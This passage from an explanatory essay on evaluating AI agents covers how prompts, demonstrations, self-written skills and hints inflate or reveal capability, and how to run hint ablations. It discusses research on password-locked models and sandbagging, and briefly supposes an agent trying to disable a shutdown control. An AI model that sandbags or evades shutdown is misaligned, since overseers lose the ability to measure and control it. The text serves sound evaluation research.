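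Prompt wordings chosen using only those five examples did 5 to 7 percentage points worse than the best wordings, which the researchers identified using additional test questions, and only slightly better than wordings chosen at random. Part of the models' apparent ability to learn from five examples had therefore come from people testing the prompts.

The same reasoning applies to choosing demonstrations. Suppose evaluators write 16 sets of examples for the queue agent, try them all and report the best result. The agent sees just two or three examples, but the evaluators chose them using the results from all 16 sets. If they want to know what the agent could have done unprompted, they should count those trials as help.

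Picking the best result also exaggerates the success rate, even when the sets are equally good. If the agent's true success rate is 50 percent with every set, and the evaluators test each set on 60 tasks, the best of the 16 will score about 61 percent on average. Retesting the chosen set on new tasks would correct this error, but the score would still include any real advantage that set has over the others.

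### Training on demonstrations

Evaluators can also fine-tune a model on demonstrations, which changes its internal settings through further training. If the model then succeeds, they can't be sure whether the training brought out an ability it already had or taught it a new one, just as with an instruction.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, studied this using models whose hidden abilities they knew. They distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model possesses a capability if it performs well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. For translating single French words into English, they would accept a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator, but not one that contains a French–English dictionary.

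A password-locked model performs well only when the prompt contains a password. To make one for programming, the researchers trained a capable model to give good solutions when the password was present and to imitate a much weaker model's poor solutions when it was absent. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could use the password to check what the model was able to do.

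Fine-tuning on good demonstrations usually worked. On tasks where the model had to write a long answer, such as a program, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered less, though the trained model still outperformed the one it imitated. Reinforcement learning sometimes worked without good demonstrations, provided the researchers could score the model's attempts.

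One solved problem is too little to teach a model to program, which suggests that the model already had the skill. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on other kinds, and sometimes on separate abilities that the researchers had hidden behind different passwords. This is further evidence, because the demonstrations couldn't have taught the model tasks they didn't contain.

Other researchers have since compared several methods on password-locked models. Fine-tuning again worked best. Putting solved examples in the prompt worked reasonably well, as did prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. Activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs, was ineffective.

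Every model in these experiments had the ability by design, so the experiments measure how often a method recovers an existing ability, not how often it produces success in a model that never had it. Finding that fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities doesn't show that it never teaches new ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had used fine-tuning to improve their capable models on most of the tasks before hiding the ability. They note that with ordinary models, it isn't always clear whether fine-tuning brings an ability out or puts it back.

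Like success with a full plan in the prompt, success after this training is weak evidence that a model already had the ability if models without the ability would often succeed too. Researchers can't use password-locked models to measure how often that happens. They would have to give the same training to models they have good reason to think lack the ability, such as models whose training data left out the subject.

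Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that sandbag (deliberately perform below their ability) for reasons of their own. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives this caveat about its own successes with training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tries to create a harder test case by using a password-locked model whose internal activity also differs when the password is missing, on the assumption that this makes the ability harder to recover.

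For a narrow task, a single demonstration can supply the whole answer, just as the combination does for the safe. If the evaluators fine-tune the queue agent on one log of somebody moving a job to the night queue, its later success won't show that it could have thought of the move before training. They would learn more by training it on a demonstration of a different way to save money, such as deleting unneeded files from expensive storage. If the agent then thought of using the night queue, the demonstration at least would not have given it the method.

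## Can agents write the guidance that helps them?

Evaluators can also keep the method out of the prompt by having the agent write its own guidance. Before giving the queue agent any jobs, they could ask it for a short guide to running long jobs cheaply on a shared machine. If the guide recommends looking for discounted queues and saving a job's state so the job can be moved, the agent already knew the method. If the agent succeeds about as often with its own guide as with a human expert's, the expert's guide probably added little to what the agent already knew.

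The opposite result, where an agent succeeds with the expert's guide but fails with its own, is harder to interpret. The agent may lack the knowledge, or it may know the crucial step and not think to write it down. Asking the agent for a guide to saving money also tells it the goal, so the test can't show whether it would have tried to save money unprompted.

Researchers have run this comparison with skills, which here means folders of files that an agent can load for a certain kind of task. A skill's main file contains instructions, such as procedures and advice about tools, and the folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. The agent usually sees only the skill's name and a short description at first, and opens the files if they look useful. In *SoK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish a skill from a tool, which performs a single operation, and from a plan,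 which an agent typically makes for one occasion.

### Skills by people and skills by agents

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared agents with no skills, with human-written skills and with skills the agents had written themselves. The current version has 87 tasks, which range from repairing a security flaw in server software to finding places at risk of flooding on a river network. A program checks the results. The human-written skills have to suit a whole class of tasks, and the project's rules forbid including the exact commands that solve a task or the expected output. The task instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to decide to use them.

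The main comparison covers 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that turns the model into an agent. Human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. With three of the combinations, the researchers also ran a version in which the agent first read the task and wrote skills for it, under instructions not to solve it directly. With Codex and Gemini CLI, a separate session did the writing and a new session then attempted the task. With Claude Code, the two stages shared a single trial. The success rates, in percent, were:

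| Harness and model | No skill | Self-written skill | Human-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Human-written skills raised success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while self-written ones lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Claude did worse with its own skills than with none, even though the researchers had set it to reason harder in the runs with its own skills.

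The first version, from February 2026, gave a milder result. It used 84 tasks and older models, and the agent wrote its skills at the start of the session in which it solved the task. Self-written skills lowered success by 1.3 points on average across five combinations, with individual results ranging from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 1.4. Human-written skills added 16.2 points on average across seven combinations. Li, Chen and colleagues concluded that models can't reliably write the procedural knowledge that helps them. That fairly describes what the agents wrote, but it doesn't show that they lacked the knowledge.

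### Did the agents lack the knowledge?

Sometimes the agent never opened the skill. Li, Chen and colleagues audited some of the runs with self-written skills, and in 10 of 12 with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never listed, read or mentioned them. The audit covered cases with extreme differences between conditions, so the share may be lower overall, and some of this is inferred from Gemini's behavior because its logs were incomplete. The contents of an unopened file can't explain a failure, or why success fell by about 11 points with these two harnesses, since an unopened file should leave success roughly unchanged. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) measures this kind of loss separately, by comparing agents that have a skill a person chose for the task with agents that have to find one in a library.

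Writing a skill also takes effort that the agent could have spent on the task. In one task, Claude Code had to export the parts of a 3D scene to files. While preparing its skill, it made a correct export and checked it, but left the result in a temporary folder because its instructions were not to solve the task yet. The run ended before it finished writing the skill, so it failed the task.

When an agent solves the task in a new session, it also starts without the reasoning behind the skill. If it had considered two methods while writing the skill and seen why one would fail, it would have to work that out again unless the skill explained it.

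Agents also followed mistakes in their own skills. One task required the mass of a scanned object, and the agent's own skill confidently stated that the scan's coordinates were in millimeters. In the solving sessions, the agent ran the skill's script without questioning this and submitted a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand, although it had done everything else correctly. The human-written skill warned against this assumption. But ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the checks to also accept answers based on millimeters. The human-written skill had evidently helped partly by telling the agent which of two defensible readings the grader originally accepted.

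Many of the best human-written skills gave this kind of help. On the ten tasks where they made the most difference, they raised success by 67 points on average. Some included a working script with well-chosen settings, and others specified the exact file format or numerical property that the automatic checks required. An agent that hasn't seen the checks can't supply these details, however much it knows about the subject. *SkillLearnBench* (2026), which reused some of these skills, found that one for planning trips mainly directed the agent to run ready-made Python scripts.

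The clearest success of a self-written skill had a similar cause. The agent wrote the skill in the grading environment, and the file listed the faulty parts of the program and every identifier the checks would look for, which made it an answer key for that one task.

Other human-written skills did supply knowledge, though it may not have been new to the model. In the flooding task, success rose from 1.9 to 68.5 percent with a skill that named a statistical distribution, the Log-Pearson Type III, and gave the function calls for using it. Fitting this distribution is the US Geological Survey's standard method for estimating how often floods occur, so the models' training data very probably covered it. Without the skill, the models used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution. One could test whether they had already learned the method by telling them only to follow the Survey's standard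 practice. If that were enough, the skill would have prompted them to apply a method from their training.

The choice of tasks also put self-written skills at a disadvantage. The review rules for the first version required tasks to be much easier with skills than without, and reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance. The benchmark was therefore bound to contain many tasks for which agents lack something a person can supply.

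Extra text probably doesn't distract agents enough to explain losses as large as those from self-written skills in *SkillsBench*. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) tested the effect of extra text with a placebo, a file about office supplies that was similar to a skill in length and format. Agents passed 68.3 percent of data science tasks with no skill, 67.5 percent with a model-written skill and 66.9 percent with the placebo. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the skills had no measurable benefit and the extra text did little harm.

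*SkillCenter* (2026) includes tasks that depend on conventions documented only in one skill. Giving the agent that skill was decisive only when the agent didn't already know its contents. In most other studies, the researchers don't know beforehand whether the agent already knows what the guidance contains.

### Documents and working tools

A human-written skill with working scripts has an obvious advantage over a few pages of text that an agent wrote in a hurry. Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, measured how much of the benefit came from the scripts and tools. They tested agents on 12 kinds of investment task, such as choosing a portfolio or estimating its losses in a crisis, and scored most answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The average scores of eight models were:

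| What the agent had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No skill | 0.366 |
| Documents it wrote itself | 0.371 |
| Human-written documents | 0.422 |
| Human-written tools | 0.561 |
| Human-written documents and tools | 0.528 |

The human-written documents added 0.056 on their own, and the software tools added 0.195. Comparing self-written documents with the complete human-written package would therefore mostly have measured the effect of the tools. The gap between self-written and human-written documents is only 0.051.

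The package did worse than the tools alone because each agent had only 12 turns, and finding and reading documents used some of them up. Writing documents used even more turns. Agents that wrote their own averaged 9.3 turns, compared with 7.5 for agents without skills, and typically processed twice as much text. They read what they had written in nearly 98 percent of runs.

Nearly two-fifths of the overall gap between self-written and human-written documents comes from one kind of task, identifying a portfolio's main risks, although these were only 40 of the 660 tasks each model attempted. Human-written documents raised the score on these tasks from 0.023 to 0.382, while self-written ones raised it only to 0.055. The grader accepted only four labels for the risks, so a correct answer in other words could lose points, as with the error labels in *AgentAtlas*. The human-written document contained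 all four labels word for word. When Bek and colleagues later corrected the scoring, the benefit of the full human-written package on these tasks fell from 0.376 to 0.079 for the six models that had worked reliably.

They also ran a smaller follow-up with four models, without the limit that had cut long documents short. Documents the agents wrote themselves raised scores by 0.039 over having no skill, and comparable human-written documents scored a further 0.066 higher. Chance would not easily explain either difference. The agents' own documents therefore provided a little over a third of the benefit of the human-written ones.

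The gain of 0.039 is fairly good evidence that the agents had useful knowledge they didn't apply when they went straight to the task. The further 0.066 is more ambiguous. It may reflect knowledge the agents lacked, but it may also reflect clearer writing, the limited turns the agents used up by writing, or grading details that only the human authors knew.

*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found the same order on two other sets of tasks. Agents did best with human-written skills, less well with skills they had created, and worst with none. Self-written guidance is therefore not always useless.

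The agent under test has to write the guidance itself, though. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote useful skills and deliberately bad ones for a different model, Qwen3-Coder-Next. On 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23 percent of the time without skills, 40 percent with the useful ones and 20 percent with the bad ones. The knowledge behind the rise to 40 percent could have come from GPT-5.5, so evaluators who knew only that an AI had written the guidance might take the rise as evidence of what Qwen3-Coder-Next already knew.

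### Skills that improve with feedback

Agents do much better at writing skills when they can find out what went wrong and try again. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, used 83 of the *SkillsBench* tasks and had a single model, GPT-6 Luna, both write the skills and use them. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Skill | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Self-written before the attempt | 42.9 |
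| Human-written | 56.4 |
| Automatically improved with feedback | 60.7 |

The second row repeats the earlier finding with a newer model, and the loss is again small when the agent writes the guidance and solves the task in the same run. For the last row, the agent started with a skill that identified the task but gave no specific guidance. It had another copy of itself attempt training tasks with the skill, read the record of those attempts, and wrote a revised version. It could make up to four versions, and a separate copy reviewed each one.

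Tao and colleagues also let the agent revise its procedure for improving skills. When the agent kept the original procedure, its final success rate was 55.9 percent, about the same as with human-written skills.

GPT-6 Luna wrote these skills without help from a person or a stronger model, but it got a lot of information along the way. It saw which automatic checks had failed, and it could read the training tasks' tests and reference solutions. It may therefore not have known everything in the skills from the start.

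One of the tasks, which again involved exporting the parts of a 3D scene, shows how much this information helped. With the initial skill, the agent failed every test attempt. Training feedback showed that all 60 individual parts were correct but that a file combining several parts was not. The agent then read the reference program that had generated the correct answers and found that it assigned each part to the nearest named group above it and placed the part by its position in the whole scene. The agent added both rules to the skill, along with a script that applied them, and passed all five test attempts. Diagnosing the error and writing the script took considerable ability, but the agent learned the grouping rule from the reference program and couldn't have known beforehand that the grader used it.

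The benefit grew with the number of versions of a skill the agent could try. On a subset of tasks where the method had worked well, the success rate was 12.5 percent without a skill, 47.5 percent after one revision, and 82.5 percent when the agent could make up to eight revisions. This suggests that the agent learned from feedback and wasn't only writing down what it already knew, since most of the gain would then probably have come from the first attempt.

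The difference between the two abilities is clearer on tasks that the agent never solved without a skill but solved at least 40 percent of the time with a human-written one. It succeeded on these tasks 1.5 percent of the time with skills it wrote before attempting them, and 29.2 percent of the time with skills it had improved through feedback. The agent could evidently learn some of what it needed through feedback, but had very little of that knowledge ready to use beforehand.

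An agent may write correct guidance on its own after getting feedback, but that doesn't show that it knew the content beforehand. So to find out what an agent knew in an unprompted run, evaluators should look at the guidance it writes before it gets any feedback.

The kind of feedback matters too. An agent in an unprompted run can see error messages from its own commands, and what it learns from them within its budget is part of its unaided ability. It normally can't read the grader's tests or a reference solution. Tao and colleagues gave their agent both kinds of information, so their results don't show how far it would have got with error messages alone.

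### Guidance that the agent didn't need

An agent may also do nearly as well without the expert's guidance, and then its failure to write equally good guidance hardly matters. Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, reanalyzed 180 attempts at 15 security challenges by an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared four amounts of guidance, with 45 attempts at each:

| Guidance | Successes | Rate |
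|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tools only | 35 | 77.8% |
| Also lessons from earlier attempts | 37 | 82.2% |
| Also attack templates, without the lessons | 38 | 84.4% |
| Lessons, templates and an overview | 39 | 86.7% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Agents had only three more successes with the templates than with the tool descriptions alone, and four more with the fullest guidance, although it was about 60 times as long.

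The study is too small to show that the guidance was useless. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the fullest version runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6, which includes the average gain in *SkillsBench*. The agent also had only ten failures left to avoid, so no guidance could have added more than about 22 points.

The 77.8 percent figure is the most useful one for an evaluator who wants to know what this agent could do alone. It shows that the agent usually didn't need the lessons or the templates, so a success with them would have been a fairly good guide to its unaided ability. The templates explain how to attack a general type of flaw, which a capable model is likely to know already. But the hints in the security tests described earlier often gave the location of a particular flaw, which a model couldn't have worked out from general knowledge alone.

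Chacko and colleagues suggest that the guidance may also have added little because the agent's tools returned quick, precisely structured results, from which it could learn what it would otherwise have needed a written procedure to learn. They haven't yet tested this, but they propose making the tools' output less informative and seeing whether skills then help more. The high success rate without guidance could explain the result equally well.

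Guidance beyond the templates may also have done some harm. In a challenge that required the agent to extract a secret from small differences in a program's running time, it succeeded in none of three attempts without guidance, two of three with the templates, and one of three with all the guidance. Judging from the logs, the added lessons seem to have pushed it toward a technique that doesn't suit such problems, but three attempts per version are too few to establish that they did harm.

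In the first version of *SkillsBench*, human-written skills lowered success on 16 of 84 tasks, by as much as 39.3 points on one that involved merging category trees. Li, Chen and colleagues later examined tasks in the current version where skills lowered success. The largest loss they list is 7.4 points, or 4 runs out of 54. On some of these tasks, the skill directed the agent to an elaborate method when a simple one would have worked, or to a tool that the agent couldn't debug. The effect also depends on the agent. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) found that on 36.78 percent of tasks, the same skills helped some combinations of model and harness and hurt others.

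## When does a hint only save search?

Some hints save an agent work it could have done itself. If an agent would try the right method in one attempt out of twenty, naming the method mostly spares it the other attempts. Its success with the hint is then fair evidence that it could have succeeded alone, given time for all those attempts. In an example from mathematics, two researchers published results obtained with hints, argued that the hints mattered little, and then tested that claim.

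### Two hints at the Mathematical Olympiad

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes software that uses a language model to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students that requires complete proofs. The model writes a proof and tries to improve it. The software then uses a different prompt to make the model look for errors, and the model revises the proof in response. The software accepts a proof only if it passes five such checks.

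In the first version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five of the six problems from 2025. For two of them, the prompt named a method. The hint for Problem 1 was to use mathematical induction, which means proving the smallest case and then showing that each case implies the next. The hint for Problem 2 was to use analytic geometry, which turns a figure into coordinates and equations.

Huang and Yang argued that general hints, such as being told to use induction, gave no insight into the particular problem and only narrowed the search. This was plausible, because induction is one of the first methods an olympiad contestant learns to try, and the hint doesn't explain how to get from one case to the next, which is usually the hard part. But the successes with hints couldn't show that the hints only saved search, because a model that would never have thought of induction could have written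 the same proof after being told to use it.

For the third version, they deleted the hints from the prompt and changed nothing else. Gemini solved both problems again but used more computation. It probably hadn't learned the solutions in the meantime, because it was released before the contest and had no web access. Its new proof for Problem 1 starts by working out the smallest case, as a proof by induction would. In a later version, Grok-4 and GPT-5 also solved both problems without hints.

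This confirmed that Gemini could find a workable method for these problems without hints, though it still relied on Huang and Yang's software for repeated checks and revisions. Gemini scored only 31.6 percent when the evaluation group MathArena had it write 32 solutions to each problem and pick the best. Huang and Yang describe the cost without hints only as higher, so it's unclear how much the hints had saved.

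### How many attempts a hint saves

Suppose that only one method works, that an agent picks it with probability *q*, and that it then succeeds with probability *s*. A single attempt without the hint succeeds with probability *qs*. With the hint, the agent always uses the right method, so the probability is *s*. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

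without the hint: 1 − (1 − *qs*)^*k*

with the hint: 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

For an agent with *q* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.4, these give:

| Attempts | Success without the hint | Success with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 2 | 4% | 64% |
| 10 | 18% | 99% |
| 35 | 51% | Nearly 100% |
| 149 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

The agent needs 35 attempts for an even chance of success without the hint, and two with it. Its first success takes an average of 50 attempts without the hint and 2.5 with it, a ratio of 20, which is 1/*q*.

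One can also measure the hint's value in bits, where each bit halves the average search. Naming the method is worth log₂(1/*q*) bits, or about 4.3 in this example. A vaguer hint is worth less. For example, one that narrows 20 equally likely methods to five is worth two bits.

A hint's value also depends on the agent. An agent that would choose induction 70 percent of the time anyway gains only about half a bit from being told to use it. Evaluators therefore can't judge how much a hint gives away just by reading it, because they also need some idea of how often the agent would have come up with the method without it.

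Some hints contain so many bits of information that no feasible search could replace them. The safe's five-digit combination has 16.6 bits, and its owner could find it by search in two weeks. A password of 12 random keyboard characters has about 79 bits, and finding it at a million guesses a second would take more than seven billion years on average. If an agent logs in after being told such a password, it has shown only that it can use a password it is given.

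An agent may also never consider the right method, however many attempts it gets. The queue agent might always assume that a job can't be moved once it has started. Then *q* is zero, and without the hint the agent's chance of success is zero for every *k*. Unlike the password, the missing idea may be simple enough for a person to think of in a minute.

It is hard to tell from failures alone whether *q* is zero or just small, since even the agent in the table would fail 35 times in a row almost half the time.

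The formula is also too optimistic if an agent keeps repeating its first idea. Suppose that *q* is 0.04 for half the tasks in a test and zero for the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is still 2 percent, but after 35 attempts the agent has solved only about 38 percent of the tasks, and it can never solve more than 50 percent. So a low success rate on single attempts doesn't show how much it would help to try again.

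The agent must also be able to recognize a success. The queue agent can compare the charges for two test jobs, and Huang and Yang's software checks each proof. An agent with no such check might write 35 answers, one of them correct, and not know which to submit. If it chose at random, it would have about a 3 percent chance of being right.

### The budget in the unprompted run

A hint that only saves search for an agent with a hundred attempts can determine whether an agent with one attempt succeeds. Evaluators who use an instructed success to explain an unprompted run therefore need to consider how many attempts the agent had in that run. If the agent in the table had only one, its chance of success without the hint was 2 percent, even though it usually succeeds within 149 attempts.

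In the olympiad software, Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per query, and it nearly always used them all on its first draft. Huang and Yang note that this isn't enough for a typical olympiad problem, so they had the model continue its work in further queries. With only one query, a hint naming the method might have determined whether the model produced a proof.

However, one run can contain many attempts. Before starting the main work, the queue agent could read several pages of documentation, submit a few small test jobs and compare their charges. If it had eight hours and permission to run tests, its budget was large even though the evaluators ran it only once. The available budget counts even if the agent doesn't use it. An agent that doesn't care about cost would spend none of those eight hours looking for a cheaper queue, but it might still have been able to find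 one.

Extra time doesn't always give an agent extra attempts. If an agent tries to disable a shutdown control and fails, it may set off an alarm, and its operators may then stop it, so it effectively has one attempt. A hint worth four bits matters a great deal in such a case, and evaluators who let the agent practice on fresh copies of the system would overestimate what it could do with a single attempt.

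### Planning hints that saved search but solved no more problems

In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) measured search directly. They used a planning program that follows a library of known procedures to break a task into smaller ones until it has a list of actions it can carry out. There are usually many ways to break down a task, so the program must search through them. A heuristic, a function that estimates how much work remains from each point, helps it explore the promising ones first. The researchers had language models write these heuristics as code.

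In one experiment, researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash an extra block of hints for each of six types of problem. The hints described what usually slowed the search and suggested ways around it. In the bartending problems, for example, all the clean shot glasses are interchangeable, and the program wastes time trying each one. The hint recommended penalties that would make the program favor some glasses over others. The researchers had taken this advice from records of earlier sessions, so it reflected a good deal of trial and error.

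The resulting functions solved 134 of 150 problems with or without the hints, but the hints reduced the search. Under the most efficient of three search algorithms, the hints let the program examine fewer points on 102 (77 percent) of the 133 problems it solved both with and without them. The share was also 77 percent under the second algorithm, and 59 percent under the third.

The typical saving was modest. On the median problem, the program examined 78 percent as many points with the hints as without them, a saving of about 0.4 bits if each halving of the search counts as one bit. On bartending and planetary rover problems, the median fell to about 30 percent, a saving of 1.7 bits. On three of the other types of problem, it hardly changed.

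These hints may do more than save search, but this test was unlikely to show it. For most types of problem, the program had already solved nearly all the problems that any version could solve, so the number solved could hardly have risen much. The budget was also generous. Gemini wrote 20 functions for each type of problem, the researchers counted the best result on each problem, and the program had up to 30 minutes per problem.

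With a tighter budget, the same saving could have led to more solutions. On a problem mentioned in the hint about shot glasses, the program had examined 2.3 million points and run out of time. After the researchers added the penalties, it needed 25,000 points and a fifth of a second. Meneguzzi and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with new sets of 20 functions, so some of the differences between problem types may be due to chance.

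### How much of a solution does a model need?

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Hint Tuning* that a longer hint often helped less than a shorter one, which one would not expect if hints only saved search. They wanted to train models to write less when solving easy problems, so they needed to measure how much reasoning each problem required.

The researchers used two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers more directly. They cut the first model's reasoning into pieces at words such as "wait" and "hmm", where it seemed to reconsider. They then gave the second model the problem alone, then with the first piece, then with the first two, and so on, until it answered correctly.

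On three sets of competition problems, the second model solved 36 to 50 percent of the problems without a hint. When it needed one, the useful part generally came early, within the first 25 pieces. In a separate collection of 1,003 problems, it solved 357 without help and 264 with part of the reasoning. It failed on the other 382 with every partial hint the researchers tried.

Longer hints did not steadily improve the results. As the researchers added more pieces to the hint, the model kept succeeding after its first success on only 25 to 32 percent of the competition problems. Fan and colleagues conclude that a few crucial steps matter more than the hint's length, and that later pieces can distract the model. This is quite plausible, because the first model's reasoning includes false starts and repeated checks.

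Chance could produce a similar pattern, though. A model that solves a problem 80 percent of the time, regardless of hint length, would fail at least once in 89 percent of cases if tested once at each of ten lengths. Unless the researchers collect many answers at each length, they can't easily distinguish the effect of a distracting piece of the hint from bad luck.

The search for the shortest sufficient hint has a related weakness, because the model gets another try with each longer hint. Suppose a model can solve a problem one time in five without help, and none of the hints helps. If it gets six tries, one for each hint length, it will still succeed at least once 74 percent of the time. The researchers would then credit the hint that happened to come before the first success. They could check for this by giving the model six tries without a hint.

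### Tests that count the hints a child needs

Educational psychologists have used graded hints for decades, and in some of their tests the number of hints is the score. One early account is Campione and Brown (1985), in *Dynamic assessment*. Ann Brown had earlier criticized memory experiments that taught children a strategy and recorded only whether they then used it. She and Joseph Campione developed a method called graduated prompting, in which the examiner prepares a series of hints from very general to very specific. The child first tries the problem alone. After each failure, the examiner gives the next hint, and stops as soon as the child can solve the problem.

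Bosma, Stevenson and Resing (2017), in *Differences in Need for Instruction*, used the method in a study of 120 Dutch second-graders with low arithmetic scores. The children had a wooden block with rows of holes of different depths, some rods and a measuring stick. They had to fill each row so that the tops of the rods were level, or rose or fell in order, while inserting as few rods as possible. If a child measured a hole but then picked a rod at random, the examiner went through a series of seven hints, including these:

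| Hint | What the examiner did | What it gave the child |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told the child to look again and asked what the task was | A reason to stop and think |
| 2 | Repeated the aim and suggested using the stick to work out the height | A tool |
| 3 | Told the child to think about the hole's depth and the height of the last rod | The relevant facts |
| 5 | Pointed to the mark on the stick level with the last rod | Most of the solution |
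| 7 | Showed the child exactly how long the rod had to be | The answer |

An ordinary test would mark a child wrong whether they needed only the first hint or needed the seventh. The child who needs only the first evidently knew how to choose a rod and had been careless or distracted, while the one who needs the seventh has shown little more than an ability to match lengths.

The researchers wrote six such series, each for a different part of the task, and the examiner chose among them according to the child's mistake. Bosma and colleagues counted the hints each child needed in each series and could distinguish four profiles of children who needed different kinds of help, which a single total would have hidden. The queue agent could likewise need several hints to discover that prices differ but none to move a job once it knows.

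Psychologists usually interpret the score as a measure of how easily a child learns. Dörfler, Golke and Artelt, in *Dynamic Assessment and its Potential for the Assessment of Reading Competence*, explain that a child who needs fewer hints counts as having a higher learning ability, which is separate from what the child could do at the start. In one model they describe, the chance of solving the *i*th problem in a test without help is

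*P* = e^*x* / (1 + e^*x*), where *x* = *θ* + (*i* − 1)*δ* − *σ*

Here *θ* is the child's initial ability, *σ* is the difficulty of the problem, and *δ* is how much the child gains from each earlier problem and the help that came with it. For example, a child whose initial ability is one unit below the difficulty has a 27 percent chance on the first problem. If *δ* is 0.5, the chance on a fifth problem of the same difficulty is 73 percent. Models with both *θ* and *δ* fit the results of such tests better than models with only one.

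Tests that include help predict later school performance slightly better than ordinary tests, according to the research that Dörfler and colleagues review. Bosma and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the number of hints was an important predictor of success at school.

The score counts every hint equally, although one may be worth four bits to a child and the next almost nothing. A child who succeeds after the third hint might also have succeeded with that hint alone, or with another try and no hint. What a child learns from the hints for one problem also applies to the next, so the test changes the ability it measures. Models such as the one above are meant to allow for this, but Dörfler and colleagues still consider scoring a central difficulty of the method.

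Evaluators of AI agents can avoid some of these problems by starting a fresh copy of the agent for each hint, so that nothing it learned from an earlier hint carries over. They can also give every copy the same number of attempts, which a psychologist can't do with one child.

Evidence for the educational benefits is also limited. In their review *Dynamic assessment*, Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018) found that support for using such tests to plan a child's teaching still came mainly from case studies. They also point out that the accuracy of the predictions depends on what happens after the test. A test may show that a struggling pupil does well with a little help, but if nobody at school provides that help, the pupil will probably go on struggling and the prediction will be wrong.

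The same is true of an agent that needs only one small hint. If it later works at a computing center that lists the price of each queue on the submission form, it will get that hint by accident. If the prices are on an obscure page instead, it may keep using the expensive queue for months.

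## How can hints be removed while the goal stays fully specified?

Evaluators can run a hint ablation to measure how much an agent depends on help, but the remaining text must still specify what the agent has to achieve. Otherwise the agent may do something reasonable, fail the check, and look less able than it is.

### Removing too much

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had agents change real software projects and graded the changes with hidden tests. Each prompt had a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names of the functions the tests would call. When the researchers removed everything except the problem statement, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7 to 8.2 percent.

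Deng and colleagues attribute the drop in the agents' scores to the tests, which accept only a narrow set of solutions, rather than to the loss of hints. Without the requirements, an agent can write a correct program and still fail because its function names differ from those the tests expect. That probably explains much of the drop, but the requirements also gave some help. In the paper's example, which adds Google Books as a data source for a library website, the requirements name several of the files to change. Separating the two effects would require checking how many of the rejected solutions were correct.

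In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this kind of check on SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training agents. Wherever a test seemed too strict, they had AI agents write a different fix that followed the task description, and then ran the test on it. In a sample of 512 tasks, tests rejected correct fixes for 74 percent of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved.

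AI models judged whether each alternative fix was reasonable, so these percentages could be somewhat off. But the small model also improved after the researchers added the missing requirements. It solved each repaired task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts, while its average on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven, so an evaluator who had seen only the first result might well have reported that the model couldn't do the task.

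Adding a requirement without giving away the solution is difficult. Zhang and colleagues accepted a repair only if two models found no leak and the task then passed the whole audit again. Of 588 attempts, 184 met both conditions.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised the earlier collection under the rule that an instruction must describe any new behavior the hidden tests check, without revealing how the original programmers produced it. One instruction led agents to report an application's name as "Sample.app" when the test expected "Sample", so the revised text specifies removing the ".app" ending. Another identified the function and the block of code to edit, and its revision specifies only which error the program should report.

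Among the tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired or dropped, the main fault was an unstated requirement in 141 and a leaked solution in 22. People who write such tasks evidently leave out requirements more often than they reveal the solution. Dan and colleagues dropped a task if its test depended on how the original fix was written, because stating that requirement would have revealed the fix. Such a task can't have an instruction that states only the goal until someone changes the test.

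### A procedure

The following steps keep the goal intact while the hints come out:

1. Fix the success check, and try it on more than one correct solution.
2. Write down the end state, the limits and the permissions.
3. Mark every other clause as a hint, and note its kind.
4. Confirm that both the agent and a competent person understand the goal text.
5. Remove the hints one kind at a time, with the same tools, budget and environment throughout.
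6. Run every case several times with each version of the prompt, and compare the versions case by case.

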